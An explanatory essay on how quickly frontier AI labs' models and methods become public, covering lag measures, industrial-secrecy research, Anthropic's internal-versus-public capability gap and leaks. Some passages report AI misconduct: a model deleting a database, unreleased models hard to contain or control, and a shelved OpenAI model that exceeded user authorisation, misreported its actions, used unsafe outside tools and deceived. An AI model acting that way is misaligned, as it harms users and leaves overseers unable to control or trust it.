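# How quickly the work of frontier AI labs becomes public, and what outsiders can infer from it

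## What outsiders want to know, and how a delay is measured

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are at or near the highest capability of the day. They do most of their work in private. A lab decides to build a model, trains it, gives it to its own staff and learns what it can do. Outsiders find out later, through an announcement, a leak, a paper, an employee who changes jobs or a rival's copy. The longer this delay, the more out of date outsiders' knowledge of AI is.

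Outside observers, meaning anyone without access to a lab's private information, want to know different things. Forecasters want to know when a capability first existed, because a trend line based on release dates puts capabilities too late. Officials want warning of a dangerous capability before it spreads. Investors want to know about products and which lab is falling behind. Rivals and academic researchers want to know the method, and the researchers also need enough detail to check the lab's claims. Journalists want information the lab has chosen not to disclose.

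Outsiders mostly want to know about a lab's projects, people and research results. Projects include the models that exist, announced or not, and what they can do. Information about people covers who works where and on what, since a lab that suddenly hires a team of chip designers is probably planning to design chips. Research results are the findings and techniques behind the models. Each kind of information can become public without the others. The public may use a model for a year without learning how the lab trained it, and a senior researcher's move may be reported the same day while the project that prompted it stays secret.

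### The life of a model

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers make it more usable by training it first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score.

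During post-training, the lab's staff start using the model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. This is internal deployment, whether or not anyone outside the lab has access. From then on, the model has practical effects, even if only on the speed of the lab's research.

Outside testing usually follows. The lab gives early access to a few specialist evaluators, government institutes or trusted customers, generally under confidentiality agreements. These testers no longer count as outsiders for this model, and what they learn stays private until the lab lets them publish it. The lab then announces the model, typically with a blog post that includes test scores and a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. General release is the day the model becomes available to anyone who signs up or pays. It may be the same day as the announcement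 or much later.

In the last stage, a team outside the lab builds a working equivalent. The team may follow a published paper, rediscover the method, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sometimes the team publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so outsiders can examine the capability directly.

These stages overlap. Labs test intermediate versions during a training run, post-training continues after staff have adopted a model, and one pretraining run may be the basis for several released products. There is therefore more than one defensible date for when a model first existed.

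### Start dates and end dates

Suppose that an invented lab builds a model on the following schedule.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Pretraining ends |
| 15 June | Staff begin to use the model for real work |
| 5 July | The model deletes a company database by mistake |
| 20 July | A news site, citing an unnamed source, reports that the model exists |
| 1 August | Outside testers get access |
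| 10 September | The lab announces the model; its system card describes the July accident |
| 1 October | Anyone can sign up and use the model |
| 1 April, next year | An outside team publishes an open-weight model with the same capability |

The public was 143 days behind, counting from the end of pretraining to the announcement. The delay was 87 days from first internal use to the announcement, and 35 days from first internal use to the news report, for readers who believed the report. All three figures are correct, so a statement that "the lag was three months" is ambiguous unless the speaker names both the start and the end.

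A disclosure lag runs from a stated internal event to the day the public could know of it. The internal event may be the end of training, the first internal use or an incident. The database accident has a disclosure lag of 67 days, from 5 July to the system card of 10 September. A release lag runs from a model's first internal use to the day the general public can use it, which was 108 days in this case. A lab that announces a model promptly but then restricts access can have a short disclosure lag and a long release lag.

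A reproduction lag is the time between a lab's first public showing of a capability or method and an outside team's working equivalent. In the example, it is 203 days, from 10 September to 1 April. The reproduction lag understates the lab's head start because it leaves out the period of private use. The lab's staff had been using the model since 15 June, 290 days before the outside team had its equivalent.

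The internal-public gap is a difference in capability on a single date, so it is measured in units of capability rather than days. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Suppose the lab's best released model scores 140 and the new one scores 146. The gap is then 6 points from 15 June until the end of September, and it closes on 1 October unless the staff have already moved on to a successor. If they have, some gap remains, even though each model reaches the public in under four months.

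Over a long period, the average gap between a lab's work and what the public can see is roughly the release lag multiplied by the pace of improvement. At a hypothetical pace of 12 points a year, a release lag of 108 days leaves the public about three and a half points behind. If the pace doubles, the gap doubles too, even if the lag stays the same.

Outsiders usually learn the later dates in such a table first. They learn the internal dates only if the lab states them or somebody leaks them, and nobody can calculate a disclosure lag until it has ended. An average of known lags therefore leaves out everything that is still secret. The older research on industrial secrets has the same weakness.

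### How long industrial secrets last

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, noting that nobody had studied the question systematically. His data came from 100 American firms, which *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes as a random sample of firms with very active research programmes in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. The detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year.

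The first figure is measured from the decision to develop something, and the second from the completed development. If a product takes two years to develop, rivals typically hear of the project while it is still under way and understand the product in detail about three years after the decision. At a frontier lab, the nearest equivalents to these two kinds of knowledge are knowing that a project exists and knowing the method behind a finished model.

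Mansfield relied on what firms told him, including their estimates of how fast the information had travelled. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen asked closely related questions in a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a leak or an imitation had occurred, but they struggled to say how long it had taken, even when asked only for a rough figure. Of the 423 firms in the main analysis, 65% reported that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, but only 82 firms gave a time. Their average was about 15 months, close to Mansfield's result three decades earlier, although the two economists had thought that digital communication might have made leaks faster. About four in ten firms put the delay at under a year, and 30% put it at 18 months or more.

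A manager who reports a leak is estimating when somebody at another company found something out. If the manager noticed only when a competing product appeared, the reported delay is too long. Leaks the manager never noticed go uncounted, as do secrets that were kept. The Flemish average of 15 months covers only information that got out, so it excludes the third of firms that reported no leak. Mansfield was wary of such evidence. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, he wrote that firms' answers to a survey about whether they would have introduced products without patents had "obvious limitations". His figure of 12 to 18 months is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how long information takes to leak to competitors in manufacturing.

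Competitors also hear things that the public does not. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel producers, most of them small mills that melt scrap. Ten of the eleven routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would telephone a counterpart met at a conference. The counterpart would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own company, and if the caller seemed likely to return the favour. Both sides kept the information from firms outside the exchange. For several years, only one mill could roll a certain shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. That ended when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

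The habit was common across the industry. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in American steelmaking and found that 83% had given technical information to colleagues at other firms during the period he studied. His interviews also pointed to a norm that recipients should refer others to the source rather than pass the information on. Under such a norm, half an industry can know a technique that no journalist or official has heard of. Mansfield's figures are therefore better read as a minimum for the delay before the public learns of a technique than as an estimate of it. Unlike steel mills, frontier labs advertise their new models, so the delay from first internal use to announcement is usually weeks or months.

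Firms can also take years to start using a technology they already know about. In the overview chapter that contains his caution about surveys, Mansfield summarised a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators took on average about 70% as long as the original innovator to get from the start of applied research to the first sale. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical experience that no patent disclosed. Adoption across a whole industry was slower still. In American coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use of an important new technique for every major firm to begin using it, though they must all have known about it for most of that time.

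The same distinction explains an estimate that at first sight contradicts Mansfield's. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, put the time that science takes to spread at about three years. They worked from citations. Their data covered 2.4 million scientific papers from 110 leading American universities and some 230,000 from 200 companies with large research budgets, all from 1981 to 1999. For each pair of groups they estimated the probability that a paper cites another paper published $L$ years earlier:

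$$p(L) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta_1 L}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta_2 L}\bigr)$$

The factor in brackets rises with time as knowledge of the older paper spreads. The factor before it falls as the paper becomes outdated, and $\alpha$ scales the whole curve for how often the groups cite each other. Because $\beta_2$ is tiny, the curve peaks very close to $L = 1/\beta_1$. For chemistry papers that cite work at other universities, $\beta_1$ is 0.351, which gives a peak at 2.85 years. Adams and colleagues used this peak, the most common lag, as their measure of speed. The mean lag is about twice as long. The peak came at 3.06 years on average between universities, at 3.3 years between companies, and at 4.8 years for patents that cite other companies' patents.

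The count in this method starts on the day a paper appears, when anyone can read it, and ends when somebody else has built on it, written up the work and published it in a journal. Much of the three years is research and publishing time. Even within a single company, where colleagues may know of a result before it is in print, citations peak at 1.7 years, about half the figure for citations between companies. Mansfield's count starts inside the firm and stops once a rival knows. Both measurements could be right, since a method could reach competitors within a year and take three more to show up in their papers.

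Adams and colleagues also used their figures to test whether companies hold back their research. If firms had delayed publication for long, their papers should have cited noticeably older work than university papers did, but the difference was only about three months. They concluded that strategic delays were slight, though the test cannot detect results that a company never publishes, since these leave no citation lag to measure.

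## From first internal use to public announcement

Labs rarely say when their staff began to use a model, so outsiders often measure the time to announcement from another event, such as the end of training, a leak or a warning from the lab. The cases with the best-documented dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022: training ends | March 2023: public launch | about 7 months |
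| o1-preview (OpenAI) | November 2023: press reports of a project called Q* | 12 September 2024: release | almost 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026: first internal use | 26 March 2026: its existence becomes public | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: first internal use | 7 April 2026: system card | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: first internal use | 9 June 2026: release of Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class | 105 days |
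| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026: OpenAI's public warning about its risks | 3 September 2026: first rollout | 27 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | August or September 2026: training ends | about 12 November 2026: release | 6 to 15 weeks |

The public announcement dates are firm, except that the date for Mythos 5.2 is uncertain by a few days. The dates of first internal use are less certain, and in several cases the released model was not quite the same as the one staff had been using.

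### How good the dates are

OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that same month. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, includes the recruitment date. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and testers' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. Safety work and further training continued until the launch, so the public got a later version than the one that existed in August. Neither date shows when OpenAI's staff began using GPT-4 for everyday work.

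The timeline for o1-preview is much less certain. It is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2023 press reports from unnamed sources described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Later reporting linked Q* to o1, but that link is outsiders' inference. The November reports described a research result, and a finished model may have come many months later. The method existed before the leak, so the ten months between those reports and o1-preview's release are a minimum for the method, but probably too long for the model. The earliest firm date for the model is 3 September 2024, nine days before release, when OpenAI gave it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

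Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with a known first day of internal use. The public learned of it through a leak 30 days later, and Anthropic published the system card 12 days after that. The figure of 105 days treats Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, as the same model as Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in this product line the two names refer to one underlying model, and that the Mythos version has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. From June, the public therefore had comparable general ability but could not use it as freely in those fields. Counting only Mythos itself gives a longer delay, which *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on AI Futures Notes, put at "4 months and counting". Public access to Fable was also interrupted, because the US government placed export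 controls on it and a rollback followed the launch.

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra in public before customers could use it. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September, with a limited set of organisations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* also places the launch in September. Astra was already running inside OpenAI on 7 August, so its release lag is longer than 27 days by an unknown amount. Its disclosure lag ended with the 7 August statement, but the starting date is not public.

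Three more Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, became public knowledge on 5 November 2026, when the nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. The public thus learned of Model 2 between 97 and 127 days after its training ended, depending on the day in July. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released about a week after the report, is a variant of Model 3, as Mowshowitz notes. The early version that METR examined was better at AI research than the released version, so the launch did not fully close the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models in that area.

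The same list includes a 2022 Anthropic model called Unreleased 2022. It has gone four years without being released and may never be. The table above leaves out such models, as any list of known lags does. It also can't show whether delays have become shorter over time, because it covers only five launches and uses four different kinds of starting date.

### The gap on Anthropic's own index

METR's report offers a way to measure the gap in capability instead of days. Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews with staff. One chart plots Anthropic's models by date and by score on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes both public models and internal snapshots, which are versions of a model saved at a particular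 moment.

Jacob Brinton worked out an average gap from this chart in a post of 24 November 2026. For each day, he compared the best model inside Anthropic with the best one in public hands. In symbols, with $I_d$ for the internal score on day $d$, $P_d$ for the public score and $N$ for the number of days, the average gap is

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\,(I_d - P_d)$$

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton reports an average of about 5 points for the period from late February, when the staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. Allowing for the period of the Fable rollback raised the average to 5.4, and another variant of the calculation lowered it to 4.5. Brinton uses the figure to argue that labs should do their own research only with models they have released.

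The average hides large swings. A gap of 8 points for a hundred days and 2 points for the next hundred also averages 5, but those two periods would feel very different to a rival or a regulator. The average also depends on the window chosen. This window starts on the day a much stronger model arrived, so a calculation that began in 2025 might give a smaller average. But the window ends just as Model 4 widened the gap again.

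The dates on the chart introduce another bias. METR dated internal snapshots from the day most Anthropic employees got access to the model, but a small team may have had it for weeks by then. Dating them from first use would have moved the internal points left and increased the average gap.

Outsiders can check Brinton's arithmetic against the chart, but not the scores. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic left the chart in, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can see both sides of the gap on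 one scale.

### From points to months

To turn 5 points into a length of time, one divides by the number of points that models gain in a year. Epoch's public index gives an obvious rate. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That gives

$$\frac{5}{15}\times 12 = 4 \text{ months}$$

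This calculation mixes two scales, and a point on one may not equal a point on the other. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, points out that Anthropic's index scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic computes them partly from private benchmarks.

The slope should therefore come from METR's chart. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) estimated in *dprkay's Shortform* that the recent trend on that chart is about 29 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic gains 5 points in about two months, half the time implied by Epoch's slope.

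A speedup in Anthropic's progress can reconcile the two results. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the current rate is 29 points a year, the earlier one was $29/1.9$, or about 15, which matches Epoch's figure. At those rates, Anthropic would once have needed roughly four months to gain 5 points and now needs two. Two months is therefore the better estimate of how far the public was behind Anthropic in mid-2026.

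The estimate is still rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With a starting slope of 15 points a year, the current slope is then between 22 and 42 points a year, so 5 points correspond to about six to twelve weeks. Individual scores are uncertain as well. In Epoch's data, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scores 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is wider than the gap Brinton calculated. Averaging over several models reduces such errors, but it does not remove a bias that affects all of them, for example if the internal benchmarks happen to favour the newest snapshots.

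The conversion also assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview may have been a larger model that raised Anthropic's score in one jump. Dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend with 1.63 times the old slope, and found that this matched the data quite well. If that is right, part of the 5 points came from a single decision to train a bigger model, and it makes little sense to call that part "two months of progress". A rival could close that part of the gap by training a model of the same size, however long that took.

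In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the released models could still claim that Mythos was a one-off step and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. Those scores also raised the estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Dprkay agrees that the one-off step cannot be the whole explanation but suspects that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The internal models have thus affected outsiders' estimates of the pace as well as of the current level.

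If Anthropic gains 29 points a year, a release lag of 105 days would leave the public about 8 points behind on average. Brinton's figure of 5 points corresponds to about 63 days, so the delay for Mythos Preview was probably longer than Anthropic's typical delay in those seven months. Dprkay noticed two internal snapshots, Model 2 and an early Model 3, with the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, a difference of about three weeks at the current pace. He takes them to be other versions of the same pretrained models.

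The index covers well-specified tasks that a benchmark can score, so users may notice a larger or smaller difference in real work. Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, which METR found hard to interpret. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, so the reported gain in individual productivity has clearly not made progress 12 times as fast.

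### Kokotajlo's estimate

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it. The guess appears in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He gave no data for it.

His count starts when the capability first exists, which may be during training, and ends with the announcement, whether or not anybody can use the model. GPT-4 took about seven months from the end of training, which is within his range. If Q* led to o1, that method took at least ten months, slightly more than his maximum. Mythos Preview took 42 days from first internal use to the system card, less than half his minimum. His minimum could still be right if the capability existed by about 7 January 2026, seven weeks before staff got the model.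 A large training run could easily have produced the capability by then, but no public date confirms this.

For Model 3, the time from the end of training to the release of a variant was 6 to 15 weeks, which includes the low end of his range. In these few cases, the estimate fits OpenAI's models from 2022 to 2024 better than Anthropic's from 2026. Brinton's average can't be used to test the estimate, because it measures how long the public waited for equal capability at one lab, and a lab can announce a model long before the public can use it.

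Kokotajlo expected the delay to grow as models approached human-level ability in all areas. A company in that position would fear a public backlash, a faster race with its rivals, or the government shutting the project down. It could also keep the secret more easily, because internal security would be tighter and AI would do work that had needed many employees. Anthropic published the Mythos system card within six weeks of first use, which is some evidence against this prediction, though he was writing about systems more capable than Mythos Preview.

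### Why labs hurry

An unreleased model earns nothing from customers and loses value as competitors catch up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. If that is right, a lab that holds a model back for four months may end up charging for something customers can download for free. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a research group concerned with monopoly power, told the site that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". These companies also need revenue and investors to pay for the next model.

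The time labs leave for outside testing is consistent with this pressure. These are the earliest dates of outside access in miclchen's list for models that also have a launch date.

| Model | Earliest outside access in the list | Launch | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (recruitment of testers) | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
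| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

Each interval is a lower bound on the time between a working version of the model and its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risk. Among the models since o1-preview, only GPT-5 had that much time between first access and launch, and METR's work on it took three weeks. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

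Competition is the most likely reason for the short intervals, but the list is not enough to prove it. Labs may have moved more of the testing in-house, or given outsiders versions closer to the finished product. The list also omits many models because nobody published how long outsiders had them. The time for outside testing fell from seven months to one or two weeks, but the total lag between the end of training and the launch fell less steeply because outside testing is only one part of it.

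### What holds a model back

Safety testing takes up part of even a short wait. A serious finding can make the wait much longer, because engineers then have to build safeguards and retest the model. The risk of misuse led to the three delays that AI Futures Notes lists from 2026: Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, the US export controls on Fable, and government limits on the release of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Governments imposed the last two, so a forecaster extrapolating from a company's past habits would have missed them.

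All three delays applied to release, but a lab can keep using a model that it may not sell. A year earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that tests just before launch come too late for several of the main dangers. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may act against its developers' intentions while it works on their computers. METR wanted labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to disclose them even in unreleased models.

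AI Futures Notes goes further and suggests that delays meant to protect the public may do harm. If a lab holds back a release for four months while its research continues at full speed, the internal-public gap grows by four months' progress. At 29 points a year, that is almost 10 points on Anthropic's index. AI Futures Notes tentatively recommends against delaying public deployment unless AI development slows as well. But releasing a model makes it available to everyone who might misuse it, and the company cannot undo an attack that a customer has already carried out. Which danger is greater depends on the model. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the harm from general release is immediate, while the harm from a wider gap builds up over the following months.

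Cost can also delay a release. A very large model needs many chips per user, so a lab may be able to serve a few thousand employees long before it can serve millions of customers, and it may prefer to wait until its engineers have made the model cheaper to run. High costs also preserve some of the insiders' advantage after launch. From a graph OpenAI published, dprkay estimated that in mid-August 2026 a researcher at the company's 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI output a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. He assumed the figure was based on customer prices and that the real cost to OpenAI might be a tenth of it. Few outside researchers could afford to use the same model on that scale.

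### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. According to the article, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some of the sources thought researchers would find a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

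In reply to Axios, a spokesperson for OpenAI said its models might take longer to come out because of stricter safety rules it had introduced. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that stronger models existed or said how much stronger they were.

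With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that such models exist, and both companies have shown some of their results. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. He also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. But "far more powerful" is imprecise, and a model that is exceptional at mathematics may be only slightly ahead on a broad index. Sources who fear a technology also have a reason to stress how powerful it is.

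The closest figures for Anthropic suggest a smaller gap than the article claims. Mythos 5.2, which is closely related to Model 3, had come out less than two weeks before the article. Model 4 followed Model 3 by about a month, which at the current pace would mean a lead of two or three points. The article could still be right about Anthropic if Model 4 was an unusually large improvement, or if the company has finished a newer model since October, when METR's data end. METR's report has no figures for OpenAI.

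According to Mills, people at both companies were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Outsiders might then benefit from the models through products for businesses, science and mathematics, without direct access to them. The release lag would be indefinite. Public scores could stay flat for a year while the labs' internal models kept improving, and a forecaster who looked only at released models would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

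## Leaks, product traces and rumours

A lab decides when to release a model, but it has less control over when people hear that the model exists. Files end up on open servers, test versions reach customers, and employees talk to reporters. These routes differ in how much they reveal to outsiders and how early.

### Anthropic's open files

Anthropic keeps the posts, images and documents for its website in a content management system. In early 2026, the system made every uploaded file public unless an employee had marked it as private, and it did not require a login. Anyone who knew how to query the system could therefore retrieve drafts that had never appeared on the site. Nolan reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible.

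Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the files separately. Fortune told Anthropic about them on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic closed the store. Fortune published its story that evening. Many of the files were discarded banners and logos, and one was a plan for a European chief executives' retreat at an English manor house. The most important was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff were already using.

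According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the draft said that training was complete and that the model belonged to a new tier called Capybara, larger and more expensive than Opus, then Anthropic's top tier. The draft also claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and set out a plan to give defenders of computer systems early access.

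Anthropic confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said the company was testing a general-purpose model with a few customers and called it "the most capable we've built to date". In the statements Nolan quotes, the company did not repeat the draft's claim that the model was far ahead of every other in cyber capabilities, and it gave no release date. It blamed the leak on human error in setting up the system and said its own AI tools had played no part.

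The draft was marketing copy, so it mostly gave readers an early look at what Anthropic already planned to tell them. If the leak did not change Anthropic's schedule, the public got this information 12 days earlier than they would have from the system card.

The second accident, which Fortune reported on 31 March, exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's popular programming tool. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to NPM, a platform where developers share software, when it should have uploaded only the finished version that computers run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, gives the size as around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

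The files contained the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. They did not include the parameters of any Claude model. A good part of a coding tool's usefulness comes from its harness, so competitors could learn from the code. Paz also found more references to Capybara and concluded that Anthropic was preparing to launch it, perhaps in fast and slow versions.

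Other technology companies have had similar accidents. In 2018, a file listing the pages on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones a few hours before their launch. Nolan suggests that such finds will become more common because AI coding tools can search huge numbers of public files for anything unusual.

### Traces in products

Companies often put the code for a new feature into an app before they switch the feature on. The app then contains text, such as menu labels and model names, that doesn't appear on screen but that users can find by examining the app's code. Tibor Blaho, who has about 39,400 followers on X, publishes discoveries of this kind. TestingCatalog, an account with 73,000 followers, reports on unreleased models and features.

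Sites that compare models are another source. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Labs sometimes enter an unreleased model under a code name to collect votes before the launch. In spring 2024, users noticed a strong model called im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. On 13 May, the day GPT-4o came out, an OpenAI researcher said the model had been a version of GPT-4o. Until then, outsiders could test the model themselves, which few other leaks allow, but they could only guess who had made it. A lab may also enter several variants and release only one.

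A company can also send some of its customers' requests to a new model without telling them. In the last week of October 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw an unfamiliar name, gpt-6.2-astra, on their usage page, while the model menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra. According to *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, 80% of one account's requests went to the old model and 19.8% to the new one. The share differed between accounts, so observers suspected an A/B test, in which a company compares two versions on different groups of users.

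TestingCatalog reported the name GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 November. A day later, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) noted in *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试* (2026) that OpenAI had not confirmed the model in its catalogue, change log or any announcement. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. It launched under the name TestingCatalog had published 15 days earlier.

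Similar clues about Anthropic were misleading. On 13 October, LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to many companies' models, automatically added an entry for claude-fable-5-5 after detecting the name in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The entry soon disappeared because Azure had not confirmed it. On 1 November, an account on X posted a screenshot showing the label "Mythos 5.5" hidden in the code of Anthropic's web page for Mythos, but the label was gone by the next day.

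Some people expected a launch that week and others in the middle of the month. The launch came between the two, on 9 November, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the models a different number from the one in the hidden label. The label may have referred to a later model, or it may have been a placeholder.

These clues differ in how strongly they suggest that a working model exists. The Codex usage page recorded requests that a system had apparently processed. A label in a web page shows only that somebody typed a name, and LiteLLM's entry was an automatic copy of another company's list.

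Some news sites ignored such differences. On 2 November, a week before Anthropic released anything, the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), which described Fable 5.5 as fully open to developers worldwide. It cited the Azure catalogue as hard proof of how much text the model could take in. It also stated, without any test results, that GPT-6.2 Astra had fixed its predecessor's tendency to exceed its authority.

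The most ambitious claim of that autumn was a fake. Somebody uploaded files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they circulated as a training snapshot of the next Mythos. Real parameters would have been more valuable than any other leak, because anyone who has them can run the model. But the numbers in these files could be regenerated from the file names, so they were probably random.

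### Staff who talk to reporters

A cancelled model may leave no trace in any product, so outsiders usually need an insider to tell them about it. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters via CNA), but it confirmed the news later that day.

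Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision under her own name. In a statement published in the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, she said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. The Journal added that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain also said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception.

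The story might not have begun as a leak. The Journal's article quoted Jain, but a company that learns a reporter already has a story can offer an interview to present the decision in its own terms. The reports that relay the article do not identify who first told the newspaper. OpenAI has not said when it made the decision, so it is also unclear how long the public took to learn of it.

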